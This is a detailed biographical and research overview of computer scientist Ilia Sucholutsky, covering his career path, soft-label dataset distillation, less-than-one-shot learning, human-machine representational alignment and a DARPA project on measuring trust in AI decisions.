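# Ilia Sucholutsky: career and research

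## Positions, mentors and collaborators from Waterloo to Purdue

Ilia Sucholutsky is a computer scientist who studies how people and machines learn from very little data, how similarly they represent the world, and how an AI system could reason alongside a person. He has been Assistant Professor of Computer Science at Purdue University since August 2026. He leads the AI Thought Partner Lab and teaches *CS 59200* (2026), a graduate seminar on AI thought partners. An AI thought partner is an AI system that reasons with a person, using a model of that person and of the world, rather than merely carrying out requests. According to *Ilia Sucholutsky*, his profile at CERIAS, Purdue's information-security research centre, the lab studies questions such as when people and models accept advice they should have questioned, and how systems that seem to help individual users affect society as a whole.

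Sucholutsky's move to Purdue is recent, and many web pages don't reflect it yet. Copies of the NYU Center for Data Science's *Faculty Fellows* list include him, and he introduces himself as a fellow there on his homepage. In Purdue University's announcement, *11 New faculty members join Purdue CS* (2026), the heading over his entry gives his title as "assistant teaching professor", but the entry itself and his CERIAS profile give it as assistant professor. The heading is almost certainly wrong, since several of his new colleagues' entries have similar mix-ups.

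### Waterloo and a mining startup

Sucholutsky earned a Bachelor of Mathematics in statistics at the University of Waterloo in Ontario (2014 to 2017). He stayed for a PhD in statistics under Matthias Schonlau, which he began in 2017 and finished in June 2021. Their first joint paper, written with Nick Guenther, appeared in *The Stata Journal* in 2017 and was about turning text into variables for statistical analysis.

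The degree was in statistics, but the thesis was about machine learning. A training example is one item of data, such as a photograph, and its label is the answer the system should learn to give for it, such as "cat". During training, the system adjusts itself until its answers fit the labels. The goal is for it to answer correctly on new photographs too. Most labels are hard labels, which assign an example to exactly one class. A soft label spreads the example over several classes, with a weight for each, so a blurry picture might be labelled 70% cat and 30% fox.

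Few-shot learning means learning to recognise a new class from only a handful of labelled examples, whereas neural networks have usually needed many for each class. A person who has seen two or three pictures of an okapi will generally recognise the next one, but a network trained from scratch on the same pictures generally will not. Much of the research in this area looks for other information the network can use, such as what it has already learned about other animals.

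Sucholutsky (2021) gave a practical motivation for his thesis, *Learning From Almost No Data*, writing that training large networks on large datasets had worked well but left behind researchers and companies without the money, computing power or data to do it. The thesis extended few-shot learning to cases where a system has fewer examples than classes to learn. It also covered methods for restoring lost data, the subject of two 2019 papers he wrote with Schonlau, Apurva Narayan and Sebastian Fischmeister.

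Sucholutsky faced the same shortage of data outside the university. From August 2020 to September 2024, he was vice-president of research and adviser at StratumAI, a startup that applies machine learning to mining. A mining company knows its rock only where it has drilled and has to estimate everything in between. In his CV, he describes the job as adapting deep learning to very sparse three-dimensional data and building geologists' knowledge into the training of the networks. This work is closely related to his thesis, but more mining data can't be scraped from the web as pictures can, because each new data point requires drilling another hole.

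### From statistics to cognitive science

From July 2021 to August 2024, Sucholutsky was a postdoctoral researcher in Tom Griffiths's Computational Cognitive Science Lab at Princeton. In *Tom Griffiths*, Griffiths describes the group's subject as the mathematical foundations of human cognition. In practice, the group studies inductive problems, where the evidence does not settle the answer and the learner has to guess well, such as working out what a word means after hearing it twice or which of two events caused a third. According to Edge's *Tom Griffiths*, Griffiths works out what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the evidence, often with Bayesian statistics (which treats learning as revising probabilities when new evidence comes in), and then compares people's behaviour with that standard.

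The move to Princeton was a smaller step than the change of department suggests, because Sucholutsky's thesis had examined how little data a learner needs. The mathematics was familiar, but the learners were now people, an obvious example of a system that can learn from few examples, and psychology experiments can test how they do it. In his early Princeton papers, he worked with Maya Malaviya, Kerem Oktar and Griffiths to give human participants the kind of learning problem he had earlier set for algorithms. With Raja Marjieh and others, he used language models to predict which things people would judge similar.

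The work on similarity is about representations. A representation is the internal encoding a person or model forms of an object, often pictured as a point in a space where similar things are close together, so a violin is near a cello and far from a lorry. Researchers can read a neural network's representation directly as a list of numbers, but they have to reconstruct a person's from answers to many questions like "is a violin more like a cello or a lorry?"

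Canada's science research council, NSERC, funded part of this period with a postdoctoral fellowship from April 2022 to March 2024. The fellowship's stated topic, encoding scientific theory into AI, sounds much like the StratumAI work on geological knowledge. In 2022 and 2023, Sucholutsky was also a research affiliate in cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's lab at MIT. In September 2024 he joined New York University's Center for Data Science as Faculty Fellow and Assistant Professor. He taught a course there on learning with small data, as he had at Princeton, and stayed until he moved to Purdue.

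### Collaborators

Sucholutsky did very little of this work alone. His group's *People* page lists the labs of his former supervisors, Schonlau and Griffiths, as collaborators, along with Tenenbaum's. Griffiths is his most frequent co-author, with more than 30 papers on Sucholutsky's *Publications* list. Katherine Collins is next, with 19, including all four from 2026. Collins did her doctoral research in machine learning at Cambridge and works on AI thought partners, with a particular interest in whether systems express their uncertainty faithfully. Her supervisor, Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, is also a regular co-author. Sucholutsky's papers with Umang Bhatt, who has held posts at NYU and the Turing Institute, are mostly about how people use a model's output and when they rely on it too heavily.

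Marjieh comes next, with 18 joint papers. He trained in physics before taking up psychology at Princeton, and he combines AI models with very large behavioural experiments to study what makes a mental representation useful. *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (John, 2026) lists him among the research fellows at Harvard's institute for natural and artificial intelligence. Many of the joint papers also involve Nori Jacoby, who runs online studies of perception, often across languages and cultures. The three have worked together on colour naming and on the speech-to-song illusion, in which a spoken phrase starts to sound sung after enough repetitions.

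Oktar, a psychologist who was at Princeton in the same years, studies why people disagree and whose advice they trust. Andi Peng was at MIT, and her papers with Sucholutsky, unlike the others, are about robotics. They cover how a robot can use language to work out which features of a scene matter for its task.

Sucholutsky's role varies a lot from paper to paper. In the Waterloo work on small data he was normally first author, with Schonlau last. On the robotics papers he is a middle author. In two preprints from 2026 he and Jacoby share last authorship, which usually marks the senior researcher. The two papers that define his later programme are group efforts. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) has thirteen authors, five of whom share first authorship, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler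 and colleagues, 2025) has 33.

### Workshops and the DARPA project

That 33-author paper developed alongside a series of workshops on representational alignment, the degree to which two agents' representations of the same objects agree. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology had been measuring it in different ways. Sucholutsky, Lukas Muttenthaler, Erin Grant, Katherine Hermann and Jascha Achterberg held the first workshop in Vienna in May 2024, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They complained that the three fields had no shared framework for passing results to one another (Re-Align, 2024).

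Its agenda included the connection with value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. This is harder than getting a system to follow instructions, because people leave most of what they care about unsaid. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to cut costs does not expect it to stop paying the staff. Representations plausibly matter because a system that does not sort the world as people do could misapply a value it had learned. Similar representations do not guarantee similar values, though, since two people may see a situation the same way and want opposite things from it.

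The second workshop, in Singapore in April 2025, added a hackathon because, as the organisers admitted, there was little consensus on which measure of similarity to use (Re-Align, 2025). Sucholutsky also helped to run a follow-up hackathon that August at a computational neuroscience conference, where some teams had to find differences between models that ought to agree (CCN, 2025). By the third workshop, in April 2026, the focus had moved from measuring alignment to using it, for example to steer a model's behaviour. Sucholutsky lists himself as an organiser of all three workshops, though AlKhamissi, Grant and Dong (2026) introduced the third in *Opening remarks*.

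Interest in representational alignment has grown. The workshop organisers counted 303 related submissions to ICLR in 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026 (*Representational Alignment (Re$^4$-Align)*, 2026). ICLR itself was growing very fast over the same years, so these figures do not show that the topic takes up a larger share of the field, and crediting the workshops with the rise would go too far.

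Sucholutsky is also a co-principal investigator on "Algorithmic Trust at Scale", a project that runs from September 2025 to March 2027 with $5 million from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The project is part of DARPA's In the Moment programme, which the agency launched with situations such as combat and medical triage in mind, where experienced people may decide differently and there is often no single right answer (DARPA, 2022). The agency wanted a way to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people whom others trust. Turek (2024), writing from DARPA, defines trust narrowly here as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm.

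Boston University's *Joshua Peterson Leads DARPA-Funded Study on AI Trust* describes what must be the same project, an 18-month effort led by Princeton with teams at NYU, Cornell and Boston. The researchers plan to generate thousands of decision problems in areas such as finance, law and medicine, and to record when people defer to an AI system and when they decide for themselves. They hope to use these data to build a "Trust Score" that predicts, before a new system is released, how much the public will trust it.

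Such a score would predict how much people will trust a system, not how much they should. If a fluent but unreliable system won people over, an accurate Trust Score for it would be high. This distinction matters because DARPA's target, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the DARPA programme's contractors, is to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. DARPA does recognise that trust can be misplaced, and its *When should machines decide?* (2024) gives the goal as AI that people are willing to trust without being foolish to do so. Sucholutsky's lab places the project in the same research programme as its work on overreliance, which means accepting or depending on an AI's output more than its reliability warrants. *Safe and trustworthy thought partners* includes understanding how people calibrate their trust as part of that research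 programme. For that purpose, a measure of deference is only useful alongside a measure of how often the system is right.

### Three lines of work

Sucholutsky's *Research* page groups his work under three headings: learning from small data, representational alignment and AI thought partners. The small-data work is the oldest, dating from about 2019, when he and Schonlau first circulated a paper on soft labels. His work on representations began with the similarity studies of 2022 and became known as "representational alignment" the following year. The thought-partner work grew out of a 2022 paper with Collins, Bhatt and Weller on bringing human judgment into the training of image classifiers, but it became a programme under its own name only in 2024.

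## Learning from very few examples

Sucholutsky's small-data work grew out of dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well. *Dataset Distillation* (2018), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, introduced the method. Sucholutsky and his PhD supervisor, Schonlau, changed one part of it, the labels, and most of their later results follow from that change.

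### Distilling images and labels

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually changes them by gradient descent, which takes many thousands of small steps. Each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Wang and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the training images instead. They wanted images that would give the network a low loss on the real data after a single training step.

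Let θ₀ be the starting weights, S the small synthetic set, D the real data and η the size of the step. One training step on S gives new weights:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(S, θ₀)

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights. The method searches for the S and η that minimize L(D, θ₁). This search requires all of the real data, so distillation saves effort in later training but does not reduce how much data anyone has to collect.

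Wang and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A small network trained on ten synthetic images, one for each digit, reached 94% accuracy, compared with 99% when trained on the full set. Each synthetic image had a fixed hard label.

However, a handwritten 3 often looks a bit like an 8, and a hard label doesn't record that resemblance. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019) therefore made the labels adjustable too in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*. If S consists of images x with labels y, the original method minimises L(D, θ₁) over x and η, while theirs minimises it over x, y and η. The weights in a label could take any value, including negative ones. For example, the learned label for the synthetic 4 had weights of 2.63 on 4, 0.90 on 3 and 0.87 on 9.

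Trained on ten images with learned labels, the same network reached 96.13% accuracy. With five images it reached 91.56%, even though it had to distinguish ten digits. Sucholutsky told TechTalks that this result surprised him and started him thinking about the more general problem (*Machine learning with less than one example*, 2020).

These figures assume a known initialisation, so the five images are useful only to a network that starts from the exact weights used in the distillation. The images look largely like noise because they encode information about those weights as well as about digits. When Sucholutsky and Schonlau distilled images for networks with random starting weights, 100 images gave an average accuracy of 82.75% with learned labels and 79.5% with hard labels, so learned labels helped in both settings. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a far simpler method, reached 92.2% using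 averages of clusters of real images.

The same paper extended distillation to text. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to a word, so the method turns each word into a list of numbers and learns synthetic "sentences" made of such lists. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, a network trained on all the data scored 87.1%. A network trained on two synthetic sentences reached 89.9% of that score with a known initialisation and about 80% of it with random ones. The researchers translated the negative sentence back into the nearest real words and got a long jumble that repeated words such as "dump", "stupid" and "shoddy".

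The abstract describes the accuracy from 20 sentences as almost the original, which is generous. One of the paper's tables implies about 80% and another gives 75%, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

### Fewer examples than classes

Less-than-one-shot (LO-shot) learning means learning N classes from fewer than N examples. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020) introduced it in *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. They illustrated it with a story about an alien zoologist who has to catch a unicorn. Nobody has a photograph of one, so people show the alien a horse and a rhinoceros and explain that a unicorn is something in between, which lets the alien recognise three animals after seeing only two.

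They studied this mathematically using k-nearest neighbours, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network. It stores labelled examples as points and classifies a new point using the k stored points closest to it. The stored points are called prototypes, since they need not be real examples. With hard labels, the classifier needs at least one prototype for every class. The soft-label version takes the labels of the k nearest prototypes, divides each label by its prototype's distance from the new point, adds them up and chooses the class with the highest total.

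Suppose one prototype is at 0 on a line and the other at 3, and the classes are horse, unicorn and rhinoceros in that order. The first prototype has the label (3/5, 2/5, 0) and the second has (0, 2/5, 3/5). The totals at a few positions are:

| Position | Horse | Unicorn | Rhinoceros | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.24 | Horse |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | Unicorn |
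| 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.20 | Rhinoceros |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.022 | Unicorn |

A point at distance a from the first prototype and b from the second scores higher for horse than for unicorn when 0.6/a is greater than 0.4/a + 0.4/b, which simplifies to b > 2a. It is therefore classified as horse only if the second prototype is more than twice as far away as the first. Between the prototypes, points are classified as horse up to position 1, unicorn from 1 to 2, and, by symmetry, rhinoceros beyond 2.

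The last row of the table shows a drawback. Far from both prototypes, the two distances are nearly equal, so a point there can't be assigned to either outer class. On a flat plane, the horse and rhinoceros classes each cover a disc of radius 2 and the unicorn class covers everything else, so a trout would count as a unicorn even though it resembles neither a horse nor a rhinoceros.

Four suitably arranged prototypes can separate ten classes, and five can separate thirteen. The main theorem is that even two can separate any finite number of classes. For four classes, the prototypes go at 0 and 4 with labels (6/14, 5/14, 3/14, 0) and (0, 3/14, 5/14, 6/14), and the class changes at 1, 2 and 3. The weights in the first label fall by 1/14, 2/14 and then 3/14, and the same pattern works for any number of classes.

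However, the labels have to become very exact. With ten classes, the two largest weights in the first label are about 15.8% and 15.4%, and an error of half a percentage point could eliminate a class. Sucholutsky and Schonlau examined how noise affects the boundaries and concluded that LO-shot learning can be made at least partially robust to it.

They also compared hard and soft labels on concentric circles, with each circle a separate class. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier draws its boundaries from straight pieces, so it needs more prototypes to follow larger circles. Their near-optimal arrangement for six circles used 51 hard-label prototypes, and this number grows roughly with the square of the number of circles. With soft labels, five prototypes were enough for the six circles, and a fixed number of prototypes can produce any number of rings.

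In all these cases the researchers knew the classes in advance and designed the prototypes by hand to fit them. The proofs show that a few labelled points can describe many classes, but not how a learner could find those points. The paper calls learning directly from a small number of real samples a major open challenge.

*One Line To Rule Them All* (Sucholutsky, Kim and colleagues, 2021) supplied part of the missing method. Its algorithm looks for groups of classes whose centres lie roughly along a line, puts a prototype at each end and calculates the prototypes' soft labels. To classify a new point, it finds the nearest line and applies the soft-label rule to the two prototypes at its ends. In simulations with ten classes and three lines, its accuracy was 81%, compared with 90% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with one point per class.

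The algorithm's accuracy fell with more classes, to 63% with 80 classes in ten dimensions, while the ordinary classifier made almost no errors. The algorithm also assumes that each class forms a single clump separate from the others, and it needs enough labelled data to locate the centres.

The paper's headline claim, over 90% of the ordinary accuracy with up to 80% fewer prototypes, seems overstated. It counts each line as one prototype, although each line has two, and the 80% seems to be an arithmetic error. The only test that fits the description used two lines for five classes, which is four prototypes instead of five.

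In his thesis, Sucholutsky organised this work around three principles: information sharing, information repackaging and information injection. He began by observing that datasets are repetitive, since removing one image from a large training set hardly affects the result. The unicorn is an example of sharing, because it is described in terms of two other animals. Distillation is a natural example of repackaging, and injection presumably means adding knowledge from outside the dataset.

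### Press coverage and later evidence

The LO-shot learning paper got a lot of attention for theoretical work on nearest neighbours. Karen Hao covered it in MIT Technology Review in October 2020 under the headline "A radical new technique lets AI learn with practically no data" (excerpted in *What I Read*, 2021). BigDATAwire (2020) described a model that could learn to identify something without seeing an example of it. A University of Waterloo press release contrasted the technique with normal training, which requires thousands of examples, and quoted Sucholutsky on using deep learning where collecting more data is too expensive or impossible.

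In *How to Make Artificial Intelligence More Democratic*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Ryan Khurana hoped that LO-shot learning would let poorer institutions back into AI research and reduce both bias and the incentive to surveil people. He acknowledged that the small datasets still needed careful engineering.

That concession undercuts most of the hopes. The five MNIST images came from a search over the full training set, and the two-prototype theorem used no dataset. Someone who could not collect the data had no way to produce either. Sucholutsky's comments were mostly more careful than the headlines. He told TechTalks that the approach should work for any classifier that can use soft labels, but that soft labels were not new and the novelty was using them in such an extreme setting.

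The idea of using soft labels has held up better than the publicity about it. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that most of the benefit of leading distillation methods came from the soft labels. They trained a new network on random real photographs, using soft labels from an already trained network. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, ten images per class gave 3.9% accuracy with hard labels and 23.9% with soft ones. SRe²L, a leading method that synthesises its images, scored 21.3%.

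There are exceptions for small datasets and very small numbers of training images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, one synthetic image per class produced accuracy of up to 53.2%, compared with 21.1% for a random photograph with a soft label. Synthetic images therefore matter most in the extreme conditions that interested Sucholutsky and Schonlau.

In another experiment, similar to the unicorn story, Qin and colleagues removed every picture of one class from the training set but left that class's weights in the labels of the other pictures. The new network still recognised the missing class, with only a small loss of accuracy. When they kept the pictures and instead deleted the class's weights from all the other labels, accuracy on that class fell to zero with one image per class. This is good evidence that the idea behind LO-shot learning works in neural networks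 on real photographs. However, the labels came from a network trained on the full dataset, so the data was again needed at an earlier stage.

Qin and colleagues credit Sucholutsky and Schonlau with recognising early on that soft labels are important, but say that testing only on MNIST limited the work's influence. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the 2019 paper also reported results on CIFAR-10 and text.

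### Less-than-one-shot learning in people

At Princeton, Sucholutsky studied whether people can do what the alien zoologist does. For *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?* (2022), Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues recruited 70 adults online and showed them stick-figure dinosaurs. Two of the dinosaurs had soft labels, presented as genetic test results, such as 25% Species 1, 25% Species 2 and 50% Species 3. Most participants never saw a pure member of any species, though some saw a dinosaur that was 100% Species 3. Participants then decided which species each new dinosaur was most closely related to.

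The dinosaur figures varied along nine features, such as the lengths and angles of body parts. The researchers generated each set of 20 by blending two figures in different proportions, so that all the dinosaurs lay on a single line in feature space, as in the setting of the two-prototype theorem. Each participant saw one of 14 pairs of labels with two sets of dinosaurs.

Participants' answers for the two sets agreed 74% of the time, and different people with the same labels agreed 68% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. The task has no correct answers, so these figures measure consistency, and people can be consistent without learning much. For two of the 14 label pairs, answers did not vary significantly with the dinosaur's position on the line. In both pairs, Species 3 had the largest share in each labelled dinosaur, so a participant could sensibly choose it every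 time. For the other twelve pairs, answers did vary with position, which is stronger evidence than the agreement rates that people were working out where each species belonged.

They don't seem to have used the machine's method, though. The model that best matched their answers inferred a typical member of each species and then compared new dinosaurs with those. It explained about 61% of the variation in responses. A model very close to the soft-label nearest-neighbour rule, which blended the two given labels according to distance, explained about 30%.

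In *Using Compositionality to Learn Many Categories from Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and Griffiths acknowledged that people find soft labels unintuitive. They taught people 22 categories from four examples by describing how creatures differed in their features, but people still had to interpret statements such as "20% tall". Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues removed the numbers in a 2025 conference paper, *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*.

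In the new experiment, participants saw four aliens and learned eight invented words, each for a feature that an alien either has or lacks. For each word, a local expert pointed at the aliens it described. "Zorp", for example, applied to the third and fourth, which had round bodies. With k examples there are 2ᵏ ways to choose which ones to point at. Only half of these patterns are usable, because a learner cannot tell a word for "round" from a word for "not round" if either could be the intended feature. Four examples can therefore teach 2³ = 8 features, and eight features can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. For k examples the total is 2^(2^(k−1)), which is doubly exponential in k.

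The study had 98 participants after exclusions. About half learned the words one at a time and took notes, and the rest went straight to the test. Those who had the lessons worked out 65% of the words on average, or about five of the eight. In the test they gave completely correct descriptions of 40% of the aliens, compared with 20% for the other group. Guessing would almost never get all eight features right, so people had clearly learned a lot from four pictures. In the taught group, 23 of the 48 people worked out "yolm", even though it applied to all four aliens and so gave them nothing to contrast.

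The figure of 256 concepts is an upper limit. Each participant saw only 30 test aliens, and every combination of known features counts as a new concept. By that standard, someone who learns the words for "red" and "large" has also learned "small and not red". This is a legitimate use of "concept", but learning 256 concepts in this sense is a much weaker result than learning 256 unrelated things.

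The researchers gave the same task to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both pictures and text. It identified 76% of the features correctly when taught one word at a time and performed at chance without the lessons. Two vision-only systems performed at chance on six of the eight features, which the researchers take as a sign that knowledge of language may help. The comparison is not strong, because they reduced each picture to two numbers before giving it to the vision-only classifiers.

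## Comparing human and machine representations

A label such as "70% cat, 30% fox" shows a learner both what an animal is and how a person sees it. In his second line of work, Sucholutsky studies whether it matters if the learner sees the animal the same way. It may not, since many image classifiers score well even though their representations are not much like a person's. In *Alignment between human and AI minds*, his lab nevertheless calls the subject its theoretical anchor.

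In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that representational alignment affects how well two agents can communicate, understand each other's decisions and predict what the other will do. Their 2023 paper *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* gives the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a twenty-first-century chemist. Both know the same materials well. But if the chemist demonstrated a reaction, the alchemist would probably learn little from it, because the alchemist has the wrong idea of which other substances are similar and should react the same way.

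### Measuring alignment

To measure alignment, researchers show both agents the same objects and collect similarity triplets, which are answers to questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?" Alignment is the share of triplets on which the two agents agree. If a person thinks a wolf is closer to a dog than to a cat, but the wolf is closer to the cat in a network's representation, the two disagree on that triplet.

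For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, or 485,100 for a hundred pictures. Researchers usually ask people to rate the similarity of pairs instead, of which a hundred pictures have only 4,950, and work out the triplets from those ratings. The method doesn't require access to a system's internals. For colours, researchers have given language models two colour codes and asked how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 1.

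Two agents with completely unrelated representations would still agree on about half of the triplets by chance. This matters for the argument that follows.

### The predicted U-shape

Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat learning as a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Alice can see a new object that Bob can't. She answers triplet questions that compare it with objects they both know, and he uses the answers to work out where it belongs in his own representation. Each answer gives him one bit of information. If their representations are perfectly aligned, the number of answers Bob needs grows at least as fast as d log n, where n is the number of known objects and d is the number of dimensions.

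If the two are misaligned, some of Alice's answers are false in Bob's representation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths model this as a noisy channel that flips each answer with probability e. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel, the amount of useful information that each answer carries:

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The number of answers Bob needs therefore grows as 1/C.

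| Error rate e | Alignment | Capacity C | Answers needed, compared with perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | Bob cannot learn |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

The last row is surprising because if Bob knows that nine in ten answers are wrong for him, he can reverse them all and be right nine times in ten. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shape, with few-shot learning best at very high and very low alignment and worst in between.

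The low arm of the U is hard to believe as a description of real networks. Bob has to know that the answers are wrong, but ordinary training gives a network no signal to reverse its labels. Very low alignment is also strange. A network that represents the world quite differently from people should be near 50%, and it could only reach 10% if it had something like a reversed measure of similarity, with a wolf closer to a teapot than to a dog.

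The channel model also assumes that errors are independent, but real misalignment is more systematic. A student who groups animals by colour will get many related comparisons wrong, and asking the same question twice won't help. However, a student who noticed the pattern could correct many errors at once.

The proof also has a gap. According to the theorem, the student whose error rate is further from 0.5 needs fewer answers, but the proof only compares the minimum numbers of answers that the two students could need. The student with the lower minimum could still need more answers.

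### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models that others had trained on ImageNet. They measured each model's alignment with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They tested few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each model 1 to 80 examples per class. They also tested robustness on three sets of harder pictures: ImageNet-A (photographs that most models misclassify), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

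They used three measures of alignment. Triplet agreement was almost interchangeable with the rank correlation between human and model similarities (the two measures correlated at 0.992). The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also uses the size of each rating, generally predicted performance best. By that measure, the average accuracies were:

| Test | Five most aligned models | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
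|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but they partly reflect how good the models are in general. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on these three tests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore also calculated correlations across all 491 models that correct for ImageNet accuracy. To test for a U-shaped relationship, they used the squared distance of each model's alignment from the average. The correlations were 0.24 for ImageNet-A, 0.17 for ImageNet-R and 0.19 for ImageNet-Sketch, so alignment explains only about 3% to 6% of the remaining variation. The effect on few-shot learning was larger, with alignment predicting about 20% of the variance when models had one example per class. It was smaller for pictures of clothing and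 smallest for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

The data do seem to show a U, but it may not be the one the theory predicts. The bottom of the theoretical U is at 50% triplet agreement, while the bottom in the test is at the average alignment of the 491 models, whatever that is. Vision models probably agree with people more often than chance. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, nine ordinary models predicted 48% of people's choices in a triplet task where guessing gets a third. If the models in the 2023 study were similar, even the least aligned were on the right-hand side of the theoretical U, where more alignment should always help.

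Another explanation for the left arm is that some training methods produce models that learn well and happen not to resemble people. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and was a good few-shot learner. Many of the 491 models are variants of one another, so the number of independent data points is far smaller.

The data are correlational. Testing for causation would require changing a model's alignment while keeping its other properties fixed, which is at least partly feasible. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models towards human similarity judgments with a method called AligNet. In the nine-model comparison, AligNet raised the share of human choices that the models predicted from 48% to 58%.

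Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from limited data and generalising well. BEiT is a clear counterexample to the idea that alignment is necessary, but correlations cannot establish that it is often sufficient. They also suggest that where high alignment is impractical, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether, but this advice depends on the left arm of the U-shaped curve, the weakest part of the argument. More convincingly, they argue that a model should match the physics rather than people on problems such as protein folding, where human intuitions are poor.

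### Labels as bundles of triplets

Nobody trains an image classifier by answering triplet questions, so the argument needs a link to ordinary labels. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, had provided one. The hard label "tiger" implies that a picture is closer to the typical tiger than to the typical zebra or horse. A soft label also ranks the zebra against the horse. With n labelled examples and k classes, the numbers of triplets are:

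hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

With ten examples and ten classes, hard labels determine 180 of the 3,420 possible triplets and soft labels determine 900. With one example per class, the soft-label share stays at about a quarter regardless of the number of classes, while the hard-label share falls from 5% with ten classes to 0.5% with a hundred. This helps explain why soft labels were so useful in Sucholutsky's small-data work.

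The researchers assume that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard label. In the ten-class example, soft labels therefore cost ten times as much but provide only five times as many triplets, so they make most sense when examples are scarcer than annotators. A cheaper compromise is to ask annotators only about the most likely classes for each picture.

The researchers tested the theory with more than a million human annotations of CIFAR-10 pictures. With eight examples per class, networks trained on hard labels had a loss of 2.20, and those trained on the best human soft labels had a loss of 2.12. Lower is better, and guessing evenly across the ten classes would give 2.30. However, hard labels softened by a formula, with no human information about the individual pictures, gave 2.13. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from the softness of the labels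 rather than from what people know about the pictures.

The 2022 paper also assumes that an error rate of e removes a share e of the triplets. At e = 0.5, this would leave half of them, while the channel formula leaves nothing. The channel formula is more convincing, because a student who can't tell which half of the answers are wrong learns nothing from them.

### A common framework, and doubts about the metrics

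*Getting aligned on representational alignment*, by Sucholutsky and colleagues, proposes a shared framework for the fields that study representations and sorts research by three objectives. Measuring means finding out how similar two systems are, as when psychologists compare the rhythms that people in different cultures expect to hear. Bridging means translating two representations into a shared space, as some systems do to connect pictures with text. Increasing means making one system more like another, for example by training a small network to imitate a large one. The U-shape study is an example of measuring, and AligNet is an example of increasing.

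Several papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about how representations are compared. Much of the criticism concerns two popular metrics: representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems' tables of pairwise similarities, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a related method.

- In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately changed how systems organised information internally while keeping their scores on such metrics matched.
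- *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a proof that two systems can be very similar by a linear measure without being similar by RSA.
- *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can report spurious similarity, depending on how many features and samples there are.

These criticisms are not aimed at triplets, but triplet agreement also depends only on distances between objects. In the 2023 study, it was nearly identical to a rank correlation of similarities, which is a common form of RSA. It must therefore miss internal organisation too. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a network works, but less so for Sucholutsky, who mainly wants to predict how it will learn.

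*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared language models with vision models and found that alignment between them did not always indicate how capable the language models were. The comparison did not involve people, so it bears only indirectly on Sucholutsky's claims.

### Concepts and values

Sucholutsky's clearest position on AI safety is that a system needs to understand people's concepts before it can learn their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants a coffee. She would prefer to go to a bakery in a closed courtyard, but the only way in is through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

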